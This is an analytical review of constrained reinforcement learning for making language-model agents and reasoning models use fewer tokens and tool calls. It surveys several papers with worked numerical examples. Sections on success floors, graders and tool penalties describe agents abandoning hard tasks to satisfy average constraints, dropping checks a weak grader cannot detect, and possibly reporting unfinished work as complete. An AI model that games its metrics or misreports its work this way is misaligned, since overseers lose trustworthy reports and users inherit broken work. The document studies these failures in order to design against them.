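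The theorem requires bounded rewards and at least one policy that satisfies every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). It also assumes that the optimization can choose any policy, including random mixtures. With neural networks, the paper shows that a duality gap can appear but shrinks in proportion to the network's error in imitating an arbitrary policy. Most networks used in reinforcement learning cannot represent arbitrary distributions, as the paper acknowledges, but this is probably less of a problem for a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. The convergence result also assumes that training finds a nearly optimal policy for whatever Lagrange multipliers are in use, which is more demanding for an agent.

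The guarantee also applies only to a single, fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the constraint must hold across a range of possible environments and the duality gap is not zero. A developer who wants the success floor to hold for new tools or unfamiliar repositories also needs a constraint that holds across a range of environments.

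Even with no duality gap, finding the right multiplier may not produce the right policy. At μ = 29.2, the agent in the example is indifferent between working on a hard task and guessing. It works on all the hard tasks if μ is any lower and on none if μ is any higher, so training with a fixed μ can't make it work on exactly 23% of them. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove that this can happen in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using the example of an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions. With unequal weights, the agent stays in one region or neglects both. At the only weights that permit the right behaviour, every policy gets the same score.

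In these cases the updates make the agent switch back and forth between abandoning the hard tasks and doing them all. With a floor of 0.80 and a step size of 20, each round of abandonment raises μ by 0.6 and each round of full effort lowers it by 2. If the agent adapted fully to each new value of μ, it would abandon the hard tasks in about 10 of every 13 rounds and do them all in the other three. Success would average 0.80 over time, but a developer who stopped training at an arbitrary moment would ship an agent with a success rate of either 0.77 or 0.90. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose giving the multiplier to the policy as an input and continuing to update it during use. Someone would then have to keep grading the deployed agent's work.

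Language-model developers often add a training penalty for moving away from a reference model, which may smooth out the jumps. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), which concerns training from human preferences, finds its constrained problem strictly concave, so each multiplier has a single best policy and the constrained quantity changes smoothly with the multiplier. In the example, suppose the reference model works on half of the hard tasks and the reference-model penalty has a weight of 0.1. Subtracting about 0.04 from the reward for each call would then lead the agent to work on roughly a quarter of the hard tasks, close to what the floor requires.

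### Meeting a floor by abandoning the hard tasks

If the floor in the example is 0.75 instead of 0.80, the agent can abandon every hard task and still comply. Training has worked correctly in that case, because this policy satisfies the constraint with the fewest calls. An extra success on a hard task takes 19 / 0.65, or about 29 calls, while a success on an easy task takes just over three. Because the floor applies to the average, the agent can choose which tasks to fail, and it saves the most calls by failing the hard ones. A floor of 0.80 helps only a little, since it raises success on hard tasks to just 0.20.

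Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, found the same weakness in limits on the average harm score of a model's responses. If scores above zero are unsafe and two responses score −10 and 5, the average meets a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation". In one experiment, the starting model's average score already met the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer. Training that penalised each unsafe response, and gave no credit for scores well below zero, reduced the number of unsafe responses.

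For an agent, the nearest equivalent is a separate success floor for each class of task. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) covers the general case, which has one multiplier for each constrained objective. If the training software weights each class's floor by that class's share of the tasks, the penalty per unit of resource use within a class is again 1 divided by its multiplier.

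| Requirement | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall success | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall floor of 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 2.6 |
| Overall floor of 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 3.5 |
| Floors of 0.90 on easy and 0.60 on hard tasks | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 5.8 |
| No saving (full effort) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 6.4 |

Per-class floors prevent the agent from abandoning tasks en masse, but they also make the possible savings much smaller, because most of the apparent savings under the overall floors came from not doing the hard tasks.

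Class floors need labels that the agent cannot influence. If the developer counts a task as hard when the current agent fails it, tasks move between classes as the agent changes. A fixed record, such as how many calls an earlier agent needed at full effort, is safer. The classes must also be fairly uniform, since successes on the easier tasks in a class can offset failures on the harder ones. A floor of 0.60 still lets the agent abandon three of the 20 hard tasks, and if some of the 20 take 40 calls each, it will abandon those.

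A developer could go further and set a floor for every task, counting only shortfalls, as Peng and colleagues do for responses. Each run either succeeds or fails, so the software would have to estimate a task's success rate from several runs. With eight runs per task and a true rate of 0.70, the estimate falls below a floor of 0.60 about one time in five, and training would then correct a shortfall that was only noise. For a related reason, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) constrains the average instead of individual responses. The paper considers limits on individual responses brittle because they make training focus on the single worst violation.

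### Average, per-run and chance constraints

A cost limit can likewise apply to the average or to every run. In the example, full effort averages 6.4 calls, so it satisfies an average limit of 6.4 even though a fifth of the runs take 20. If no run may exceed ten calls, the agent cannot finish any hard task, and its success falls to 0.77. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a stricter kind of constraint, which must hold at every step, such as the maximum torque on a robot's joint. Because such limits are hard to learn, engineers often enforce them with an external mechanism, as a cutoff does for an agent's budget.

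A chance constraint lies in between and limits how often something may happen. If at most 10% of runs may exceed ten calls, the agent can work properly on half the hard tasks, and its success rate is 0.835 at an average of 4.5 calls. Training can handle this constraint in the same way as a limit on an average. Each run gets a 1 if it exceeds ten calls and a 0 otherwise, and the average of these values is the probability of exceeding the limit. In Paternain and colleagues' test, a simulated agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability, and it learned to take a longer route over a safe one.

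A success floor is already a chance constraint, because the average of a score that is 1 or 0 is a probability. A developer can also set the floor on within-budget success, counting only runs that solve the task without exceeding the budget. This makes sense only if the budget suits the tasks. With a budget of ten calls, for example, a hard task that needs more would count as a failure even when solved, and the agent would have no reason to attempt it.

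### When the requirement changes or is out of reach

A policy trained for one budget may be wrong for another. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, credit Carrara and colleagues (2019) with the budgeted Markov decision process, in which the user can change the limit without retraining. In the example, a policy that adapts to its budget should guess on all the hard tasks when its average budget is 2.6 calls, work on half of them at 4.5, and work on all of them at 6.4. One way to train such a policy is to show the agent its budget and keep a separate multiplier for each budget. The router of Bhatti and colleagues handles floors similarly, taking the accuracy target as an input.

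Some requirements cannot be met. The agent in the example can't exceed 0.90, so with a floor of 0.95 the shortfall is always at least 0.05. At a step size of 20, the multiplier rises by at least 1 at every update. Paternain and colleagues note that the multiplier of an infeasible problem is infinite, so the penalty for a call, relative to the reward for success, tends to zero and the agent loses any reason to limit its calls. The multiplier also stays high after the agent improves enough to meet the floor. If μ has climbed from 10 to 110 and the agent then reaches 0.96, each update lowers μ by only 0.2, so it takes 500 updates to return to 10. A cap on the multiplier would prevent this.

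The multiplier on cost is the price itself, and it keeps rising while the agent exceeds the cost limit. In the example, every policy uses at least 2.6 calls per task, so a limit of 2 would make the price rise without end. A real agent can always stop, so it would eventually abandon even the easy tasks. A cost limit that is too low therefore teaches the agent to give up, whereas a success floor that is too high wastes money. For a developer who worries more about early stopping than about cost, this favours setting a success floor and keeping a generous cutoff to guard against runaway runs.

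Impossible tasks make it harder to set a success floor for each class of tasks. If a quarter of the tasks in a class need a password that the agent cannot get, the success rate in that class cannot exceed 0.75. A floor above 0.75 would cause training to keep reducing the penalty for fruitless work. The developer has to exclude the impossible tasks from the success rate or grade a justified refusal as a success.

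### Sampling error

The update uses the measured success rate, which differs from the true rate by chance. For an agent that succeeds with probability 0.80, measured on 200 independent tasks, the standard error is the square root of 0.80 × 0.20 / 200, or about 0.028. With a step size of 20, an error of that size moves the multiplier by almost 0.6, about as much as a real shortfall of three percentage points would. In the example, an agent that abandons every hard task has a true success rate of 0.77, but it would appear to meet a floor of 0.80 about one time in six.

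Setting a separate floor for each class makes the problem worse because each class has fewer tasks. If 40 of the 200 tasks are hard and the agent succeeds on 70% of them, the standard error of that success rate is about 0.072. Reducing it to 0.028 takes about 260 hard tasks, or 1,300 tasks in all if the mix stays the same. Developers can reduce the total by testing a larger share of hard tasks than the natural mix contains.

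Minimising cost pushes the agent's success rate down to the floor, where a small measurement error can hide a breach. It also favours policies that happened to do well on the tasks used for the update, which is a reason to make the final measurement on new tasks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that constraining average harm does not formally guarantee that the trained model satisfies the constraint. The paper uses the Seldonian framework, which requires an algorithm to satisfy a constraint with a stated probability. With a floor of 0.80 and one test of 200 new tasks, a simple version of this approach would accept the agent only if it succeeded on at least about 85% of them. An agent whose true success rate was 0.80 would then pass about one time in 20. A cheaper agent that must stay close to an existing one needs a similar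 allowance, called a non-inferiority margin.

### What the floor leaves unprotected

More data cannot correct a grader that measures the wrong thing. If the grader detects only one error in five, the finished but unchecked work from the previous section has a recorded success rate of 0.98. That is above a floor of 0.95, so the multiplier falls, the penalty on resource use rises, and the agent drops the check. The true success rate is then 0.90, which is below the floor. The router of Bhatti and colleagues is open to the same problem, because another language model judges accuracy on one of its two collections.

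A floor on success also does not restrict what the agent says about its failures. An agent that succeeds in 80% of its runs meets an 80% floor whether it reports the other 20% as unfinished or claims they are complete. A developer can add a separate constraint, with its own multiplier, that limits false claims of completion to, for instance, 1% of runs. The training software would then have to compare the agent's final report with the actual state of the work.

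## Training experiments: shorter single answers

Most methods for making language models use fewer resources were first developed for single answers rather than for agents. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, much of which can be unnecessary. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows a small model that keeps reconsidering its answer to "1+1=?". In these experiments, the budget is measured in tokens, and stopping early means answering after less reasoning.

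Unless stated otherwise, the models below are two small DeepSeek reasoning models, with 1.5 billion (1.5B) and 7 billion (7B) parameters. The tests are maths problems with known answers. GSM8K has grade-school problems, MATH has high-school competition problems (several papers use a subset of 500), and AIME 2024 has 30 much harder ones.

### Cutting answers off

The simplest design, truncation, ends an answer at a fixed length and treats it as wrong:

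reward = 1 if the answer is correct and within the limit, otherwise 0.

A short failed answer earns no more than a long one, so this reward doesn't encourage giving up quickly. But it gives no credit for correct reasoning that doesn't fit within the length limit.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues tried truncation on the 1.5B model. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the average answer on four maths tests shrank from 10,177 tokens to 2,915, and accuracy fell only from 56.9% to 55.3%. With a limit of 4,096, accuracy fell to 49.4%, and the largest drop was on AIME, from 28.9% to 19.2%. More than 75% of AIME answers exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH.

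Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, blame such losses on the training algorithm. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, all 16 attempts earned zero on nearly half of their training questions at the start, so GRPO learned nothing from those questions. They made three changes:

- They divided advantages by the spread of the whole batch instead of each group's own spread.
- They raised the upper clipping limit, which had been blocking updates to words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that often open a new line of reasoning.
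- They discarded questions on which every attempt earned the same reward, and drew replacements.

The trained 7B model used 69% fewer tokens on average, and the 1.5B model 77% fewer. Neither lost accuracy on any of the five tests (MATH, AIME 2024, AMC, Minerva and OlympiadBench). All five consist of maths or quantitative problems, so the claim of 70% shorter answers with no loss of accuracy covers only that kind of question. It also didn't hold for a stronger model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, which lost almost three points on AIME. The authors suspect that public training questions were too easy for it. They recovered the loss by adding only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaled down, to the original model. Its answers were still 46% shorter.

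### Penalties with a slope

Truncation treats a correct answer that is one token too long as a failure. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and academic partners, softens that edge. As *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes it, the reward declines gradually once an answer passes a length threshold. A simple graded penalty of this kind is

penalty = (length − start) / (limit − start),

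held at 0 before the start and at 1 beyond the limit. If the penalty starts at 3,000 tokens and the limit is 4,000, a correct answer of 3,500 tokens earns 0.5 instead of 1. A wrong answer of the same length earns −0.5, however, while a wrong answer of 500 tokens earns 0, so quick failures beat slow ones near the limit. *DAPO* also discards questions that every attempt gets right or every attempt gets wrong, and those are the groups in which such a preference does most harm. Its changes were meant for long reasoning, so it is a source of techniques here more than evidence about short answers.

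A fixed threshold still ignores how hard the question is. The Powered Length Penalty, from Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, uses the length of the answer as a sign of difficulty. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns

reward = 1 + α / length^γ,

where α sets the strength of the penalty and γ is 0.5. With α at 4, a correct answer of 300 tokens earns 0.07 more than one of 600, but one of 7,000 earns only 0.008 more than one of 10,000. The pressure is therefore weak on questions that need long answers. It also grows as answers shrink, so nothing in the formula tells the model when they are short enough.

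Training used 3,200 GSM8K questions. With α at 2, the 1.5B model's accuracy improved on all three tests. On GSM8K it rose from 76.5% to 86.2%, with 18% fewer tokens. The paper's headline row for this model shows better results, but it combines two settings of α. With α at 4, the 7B model cut its GSM8K answers from 1,629 tokens to 218 and lost 2.5 points of accuracy. With α at 10, it lost 5 points on GSM8K, and it lost more on the two tests that were harder than its training questions, 13.5 points on MATH and 12.4 on AIME.

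Ling and colleagues also tried GRPO and abandoned it. Dividing by the standard deviation led the model to prioritize brevity over accuracy, as expected from the arithmetic for agents. Their final method compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others, without dividing by the standard deviation.

LASER, the method of Liu, Zhou and colleagues, pays a bonus for brevity instead:

reward = correctness score + 0.5 if the answer is correct and within a target length.

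A long correct answer keeps its full correctness score, and a wrong answer gains nothing by being short. In a variant called LASER-D, the target length also depends on the question's difficulty. The software sorts questions into easy, medium and hard by how many attempts succeed, and regularly resets each group's target to the shortest length expected to yield at least one correct answer. With this variant, the 1.5B model's average accuracy on four tests rose from 56.9% to 60.3%, while its answers shrank from 10,177 tokens to 3,520.

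### A length named in the prompt

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put the desired length in the prompt and trained the model to comply, so the user can choose how much reasoning to buy. The "exact" version uses

reward = correctness − α × |length − requested length|.

This penalises answers that are too short as well as those that are too long, an unusual protection against stopping early, but it can also cause padding. When *LACONIC* compared length-control methods on DeepScaleR-1.5B, a further-trained version of the 1.5B model, L1's exact version wrote about 4,000 tokens on every test. That was more than the original model's 3,019 on MATH but about half its 8,140 on AIME, where accuracy fell from 38.8% to 22.0%. A requested length helps only if whoever writes the prompt knows roughly how much work the question needs.

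### When a small token cost is harmless

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* that a sufficiently small penalty per token need not reduce accuracy. They multiply the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens and γ is slightly below 1. For γ near 1, this is almost the same as subtracting 1 − γ from the reward for each reasoning token when the answer is correct.

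They prove that when γ is close enough to 1, the best available policy has the highest possible success rate and, among policies with that rate, the shortest successful answers. The proof assumes a limit on answer length, a grader that gives exactly 1 or 0, and a finite set of policies.

How small the penalty per token must be depends on the alternative policies. Suppose a thorough policy succeeds 80% of the time with 1,000 reasoning tokens, and a hasty one 79% of the time with 300. The thorough policy earns more reward only if the penalty is below about 0.000018 per token. If the hasty policy succeeded 79.9% of the time, that limit would be ten times lower. The theorem shows that a safe penalty exists, but it doesn't give its size or guarantee that training will find the best policy. The experiments also used GRPO, which in its usual form would cancel out the size of a small penalty whenever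 every answer in a group is correct.

The researchers tried several values of γ and kept the one that gave the shortest answers while matching ordinary training's accuracy on the training questions. Their comparison isolates the effect of the discount better than most, because both models received reinforcement learning and only one had the discount. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct scored 91.1% with and without the discount, but used 170 tokens with it and 218 without. Across four models and six tests, the discount shortened answers by 13% to 43%, and the largest loss in accuracy was 1.2 points, for the Phi-4 model on OlympiadBench. When the researchers lowered γ further on another model, accuracy fell.

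They also warn that if the policy changes too quickly, the model "learns to stop early and forgets how to reason". To prevent this, they kept the policy close to a regularly updated copy of itself. When they discounted the final answer as well as the reasoning, the GSM8K score fell by up to one point, partly because the model sometimes dropped zeros from long numbers.

### Constraints on length and on accuracy

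*LACONIC* maximises accuracy while keeping the average answer within a token budget B. With the multiplier written as λ, each answer earns

correctness − λ × max(0, length / B − 1).

A version without the zero floor collapsed early in training into extremely short, useless answers, because without the floor the formula rewards wrong answers for being short. With λ at 0.3 and B at 1,500, a wrong answer of 150 tokens would earn 0.27 without the floor, but earns nothing with it. The method also caps λ so that a long correct answer need not score below a short wrong one. A short wrong answer still scores higher than a wrong answer that runs over budget, so some incentive to give up on hard questions remains.

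During training, the average length settled near the budget, but it was higher in testing. DeepScaleR-1.5B, trained with a budget of 2,000 tokens, averaged 2,462 across four tests and 3,976 on AIME. The constraint applied to average length on the training mix, and the harder test questions needed more tokens. Tightening the budget from 2,000 to 1,000 lowered accuracy by about two points on MATH and almost seven on AIME. The method set no minimum accuracy, so nothing in it prevented this drop.

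Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, constrain accuracy instead. Their model can skip its chain of thought and write the solution directly, and the objective is

most answers without thinking, subject to accuracy ≥ the original model's accuracy.

They then replace the constraint with a fixed bonus, δ, for skipping. Training favours skipping on a question whenever it lowers accuracy by less than δ, so a δ of 0.05 allows a drop of up to five percentage points. They also make half of the training answers skip thinking and half include it. Without this split, the model never skips, and the split also keeps it from settling permanently on either option.

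Nothing adjusts δ if accuracy falls below the reference, so whether the constraint holds depends on the chosen value. For the 1.5B model it did at 0.05, but not at 0.1:

| Bonus for skipping | GSM8K accuracy | MATH accuracy | AIME accuracy | AIME answers without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.0% | 80.6% | 29.4% | 0% |
| δ = 0 | 84.6% | 86.0% | 34.8% | 0.2% |
| δ = 0.05 | 83.1% | 82.0% | 31.0% | 40.4% |
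| δ = 0.1 | 82.5% | 78.2% | 26.7% | 83.5% |

At δ = 0.1, the model scored well above the reference on GSM8K but below it on the two harder tests. I think the δ = 0 row matters more than the breach for interpreting this whole literature.

The same training without any bonus for skipping raised accuracy on all three tests. With a bonus of 0.05, the model lost most of that gain on MATH and AIME but still beat the original. A minimum accuracy requirement set at the original model's level can therefore miss a real loss.

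### What the missing tokens contained

Liu, Dong and colleagues counted the reasoning steps in answers to AIME problems, along with words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively" that often introduce a second look. The 7B model's average answer fell from 461 steps to 118, and from 207 such words to 51, so self-checking seems to have shrunk roughly in proportion to the rest of the answer. Even in correct answers, the number of these words fell from 85 to 28. The biggest cut came in wrong answers, from 736 steps to 131. Accuracy on AIME didn't fall, so most of the extra steps had not been turning wrong answers into correct ones.

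Liu, Zhou and colleagues used another language model to classify the reasoning in AIME answers as training proceeded. Backtracking fell from over 30% of the classified behaviours to just above 10%, while verification's share stayed stable. Because the answers became much shorter, a stable share probably still means fewer checks. Neither study tested whether the missing checks would have caught errors.

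In experiments by Ling and colleagues, the model kept the separate thinking part of its answers more often on harder benchmarks, where it was most likely to need it. That part survived in only 26 of 1,319 answers on GSM8K, but in 162 of 500 on MATH and all 30 on AIME.

### Hard and unfamiliar questions

| Method | Model | MATH accuracy | AIME accuracy | Tokens on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation at 8,192 | 1.5B | 83.9% → 81.8% | 28.9% → 24.8% | 15,956 → 4,465 |
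| DLER | 7B | 93.6% → 94.2% | 55.4% → 55.6% | 13,241 → 3,230 |
| DLER | Nemotron 8B | 95.4% → 95.0% | 66.4% → 63.5% | 9,899 → 3,867 |
| Powered Length Penalty, α = 4 | 7B | 92.4% → 91.3% | 54.7% → 55.7% | 12,816 → 9,056 |
| LASER-D | 7B | 92.6% → 92.2% | 53.1% → 58.3% | 13,414 → 5,379 |
| LASER-DE, a close variant | 32B | 94.4% → 93.2% | 71.7% → 70.8% | 10,335 → 6,785 |
| LACONIC, budget 2,000 | DeepScaleR-1.5B | 85.9% → 85.6% | 38.8% → 34.8% | 8,140 → 3,976 |
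| AdaptThink, δ = 0.05 | 7B | 90.2% → 92.0% | 53.5% → 55.6% | 10,306 → 8,599 |

The two models that started with the highest AIME scores both lost accuracy on that test. They may have had less to gain from further training. In weaker models, those gains could make up for the accuracy lost by shortening answers. The differences are small, though, and one AIME question is worth 3.3 points. Some gains also disappeared on retesting. When Liu, Dong and colleagues gave the 7B AdaptThink model room for 32,000 tokens, it scored below its base model on four of five tests. The original evaluation had allowed 16,000, which may have cut off more of the base model's long answers.

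In tests outside mathematics, training for shorter answers did little harm to accuracy, but these tests are weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues' 7B model scored 63.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, compared with 63.4% before training, and used about a third fewer tokens. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the model trained with *LACONIC* scored 27.2%, compared with 28.9% for one trained with ordinary GRPO. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so accuracy had little room to fall.

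### What a single answer leaves out

A maths question contains everything needed to solve it, so a model that skips a check loses a chance to correct a mistake, but no outside information. But the agent repairing auth.ts has to run the tests to determine whether they pass, however long it reasons. Its checks also use tool calls and add waiting time, so savings in reasoning tokens don't show how much checking an agent can safely skip.

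A wrong answer to a maths question also leaves no half-finished work, whereas an agent that stops halfway can leave a file partly edited, and the next person to use it may not know. The graders in these experiments compared a final answer with a known solution. They had no partial work to inspect and no report of completion to check against it, so the results cannot show whether training for brevity makes a model more likely to report unfinished work as finished.

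## Training experiments: penalties on tool calls

An agent that answers questions with a search engine can make fewer calls by skipping searches that add nothing, or by answering before it has found enough information. A fixed penalty per call encourages both, so researchers have looked for ways to penalize wasted calls more than useful ones.

### The cheapest run that worked

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, assume that for each question and each model there is a smallest number of tool calls that leads to a correct answer. Their method, OTC-PO, tries to train the agent towards that number. It multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that shrinks as calls increase, so a wrong answer gains nothing by being quick. In the version for PPO, an older training method with a critic, the factor is

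cos(m × π / (2m + c)),

where m is the number of calls and c controls how fast the factor falls. If c were 4, a correct answer would earn 1 with no calls, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.50 with four.

The GRPO version compares each run with the correct run that used the fewest tool calls on the same question, and it can keep lowering that minimum as training finds correct runs with fewer calls. A lucky guess made without searching can therefore set the minimum to zero. Suppose four runs in each group guess, and each guess has a 10% chance of being right. Then at least one guess is right in 34% of groups. After five passes through the training questions, there is an 88% chance that the minimum for a given question has dropped to zero. Once it has, every search on that question counts as excess.

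The researchers trained Qwen models of 1.5B to 7B parameters to use a search engine or a code interpreter. Calls fell by up to 68.3%, with accuracy they describe as comparable. Their measure of tool productivity, the number of correct answers divided by the number of calls, rose by up to 215.4%. An agent can also raise this measure by giving up on hard tasks. In the earlier example of 80 easy and 20 hard tasks, full effort yields 90 successes from 640 calls, or 0.14 per call. Guessing on every hard task yields only 77 successes, but from 260 calls, which doubles productivity to 0.30 per call.

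Later comparisons are less favourable on accuracy. *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a rival method that adjusts the penalty for difficulty, reports losses for OTC on a 1.5B model, including a 14.2% drop in exact-match score. The comparison is loose because the OTC results allowed three calls per question and the AdaTIR results allowed one. These measures count only answers and calls, so they don't show whether an agent dropped a check or a needless search.

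### Collapse in the largest model

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, built their own version of OTC-PO and used it to train newer Qwen3.5 models with 4B, 9B and 27B parameters. The agents could search the web, read pages, run Python and open files. The 27B model's average fell to 0.01 tool calls per run after step 300. This is call collapse, in which an agent almost stops using tools because each call lowers its reward. The 4B and 9B models did not collapse during training.

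When the researchers trained the 27B model again for 1,000 steps, it again ended up making no tool calls. Its success rate on the training questions also fell, so it had not simply learned to do without tools. It would have had little chance to relearn their value, because at 0.01 calls per run, at most about one in twelve groups of eight runs contains a call. GRPO can therefore rarely compare a run that uses tools with one that doesn't.

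The direction of the result fits the proposition from the theory section that direct answers replace calls to tools that add too little accuracy to offset their penalty. The researchers' own method also penalizes calls, and it did not collapse with the same learning rate and number of steps, which suggests that the design of OTC-PO's reward was responsible. It is less clear why only the largest model collapsed. The reason may be that a larger model can answer more questions from memory, so a search adds less. But the 27B model also trained with a higher learning rate than the smaller ones, 0.00001 against 0.000006, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of size and learning rate. A run with the same settings and no penalty on calls would have made the penalty's role clearer.

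### Budgets fixed before training

Ye and colleagues' method, CARE-PO, replaces the moving minimum with a reference budget for each task. The researchers start from a successful run in an existing dataset, often a long and wasteful one. A language model reduces this source run to the steps the answer depends on, and the number of those steps becomes the budget. The model also lists the evidence those steps must find. They then use a second prompt to check the estimate, presuming that it is too low. The 300 training tasks have budgets of three to five calls, while their source runs made seven to 12. The budget never changes during training, so a lucky guess can't lower it.

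The reward uses a cost, u, which measures how many budgets a run has spent:

u = (calls + exact repeats) / reference budget + share of the evidence not found.

An exact repeat counts twice. Missing half the evidence costs as much as spending half the budget, which removes the saving from answering without looking. The full reward is

value × [1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ × (1 − u))].

The value is 1 for a correct answer. For a wrong answer, it is a small credit b times the share of the evidence found. The tanh keeps the bracketed term between 0.5 and 1.5, and γ sets the penalty for a call.

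The last factor in the penalty is an effort tag in the prompt. γ is 1.5 at the low setting and two thirds at the high setting, so the penalty for a call is 2.25 times as large at low effort. Each training run draws a setting at random, and a single model learns both. The table uses the high setting, where b is 0.30, and a task with a budget of four calls.

| Run | Calls | Evidence found | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
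|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate guess | 0 | none | 1.00 | 0 |
| Stop halfway | 2 | half | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Efficient search | 2 | all | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| Search on budget | 4 | all | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Wasteful search | 8 | all | 0.71 | 0.21 |

An additive penalty on tool calls scores failed runs higher the sooner they end. This reward instead ranks an immediate guess last among failed runs, and ranks a run that gathered all the evidence before failing above one that gave up halfway.

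The agent would still learn nothing from a group in which every run guesses wrongly without making calls, since all the rewards would be zero. Ye and colleagues therefore add the source run to each group of eight as a ninth member. If the source run made ten calls on a task with a budget of four, it gets a reward of about 0.55 at the neutral penalty, which applies when there is no effort tag. This raises the group's mean to 0.06, above the reward for all eight guesses, so training pushes the agent away from guessing and towards the source run. In groups that already do well, the source run usually scores below the mean, and the software then sets its advantage to zero so that the agent doesn't learn to avoid it.

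This design discourages guessing, but it still penalizes checking. Suppose an agent has all the evidence after four calls and is right with probability 0.90, and a fifth call would raise that to 0.95. At the high setting, the extra call lowers the expected reward from 0.93 to about 0.89, so the agent does better to answer without checking. The penalty for the extra call is even larger at the low setting.

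### Fewer calls, and some that mattered

The main test was GAIA, a set of questions that require long searches with several tools. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of calls on 165 questions, over three runs.

| Model | Before training | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5%, 8.27 | 28.1%, 4.14 | 31.9%, 5.01 | 31.9%, 7.60 |
| 9B | 40.2%, 8.26 | 40.6%, 5.01 | 39.8%, 3.42 | 43.8%, 4.44 |
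| 27B | 51.3%, 10.66 | 52.1%, 5.57 | 57.4%, 5.20 | 54.7%, 6.12 |

The 27B result for OTC-PO comes from a checkpoint saved before the collapse. Even OTC-PO roughly halved the calls on GAIA without reducing success, so a simple penalty can work well while training remains stable. However, none of the compared models was trained by reinforcement learning with success as the only reward. The penalties could therefore have lowered success relative to such a model without these results showing it, as is also true of some of the single-answer results.

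Over half of the saving (58.5%) came from having fewer runs that used up the limit of 20 calls. Before training, 15.6% of the 9B model's runs did so, and almost all of those gave a wrong answer. At low effort, this fell to 1.4%. Another language model classified each call, and by its labels 58% of the saving was repeated calls, 20% was calls that brought no new information, and 21% was necessary calls. Since the agent made 4.84 fewer calls per question, it dropped about one necessary call per question on average. An unchanged success rate may therefore combine gains from avoiding long, unproductive searches with losses from stopping too soon.

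Those losses are easier to see on shorter questions, where there is less waste to remove. On 2Wiki, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, the 9B model's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort, below OTC-PO's 70.6%. At 4B, OTC-PO removed too many calls, and its accuracy dropped from 66.0% to 52.0% as its average number of calls fell from 3.09 to 1.51. The 4B and 27B models trained with CARE-PO showed no significant loss on any of the four short-question tests.

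The study comes closer than most to measuring verification, but it classes much of that verification as waste. One of its categories, "over-verification", covers further checks of a fact after the agent has enough information to answer. In one GAIA example, the 27B model made three calls at low effort, including one confirming search, and seven at high effort. All four extra calls were checks, and both answers were correct. The researchers didn't test how often such checks catch an error. Also, a question with a short final answer gives the agent little opportunity to claim work it hasn't done.

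### A penalty that depends on difficulty

In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) object that ordinary training rarely shows whether a question needs a tool at all, because nearly every run uses one. Their method, EAPO, runs each question 16 times and forbids tools in at least two of the runs, both in the prompt and by disabling the tools. It then multiplies each run's reward R by a factor:

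reward = [d + (1 − d) × ε] × R, with ε = exp(−β × (c − c_min)).

Here d is the difficulty, measured as the share of the 16 runs that failed. c is the run's number of calls, c_min is the fewest calls in any correct run, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A run that uses no tools gets no penalty.

With β at 0.2, a correct run that makes three more calls than necessary earns 0.61 on an easy question, where two of the 16 runs fail, and 0.94 on a hard one, where 14 fail. The researchers' main experiments used β = 1, which lowers these rewards to 0.17 and 0.88. The weighting also limits the harm from lucky guesses. If one of two correct runs on a hard question was a guess without tools, the other can still make three calls and keep most of its reward. And because an agent fails more questions early in training, the penalty starts out weak. In the experiments, the value of β made little difference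 for roughly the first 25 steps, but values that were too high reduced accuracy later.

The same weighting discourages checking more than it discourages effort on hard questions, because a check usually comes at the end of work that is already likely to be right, and the formula treats such tasks as easy. In the theory section's example of finished work, two further calls raise success from 0.90 to 0.95. If unchecked runs set c_min and half the runs check, the checked runs receive a higher average reward only when β is below about 0.03.

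Chen and colleagues compared EAPO with ordinary GRPO, so unlike the GAIA results, theirs have a trained baseline with no charge for calls. For the 7B model:

| Test | GRPO score | EAPO score | GRPO calls | EAPO calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, four tests (F1) | 46.8 | 51.6 | 2.87 | 2.08 |
| Mathematics, five tests (accuracy) | 60.2% | 63.5% | 0.96 | 0.99 |

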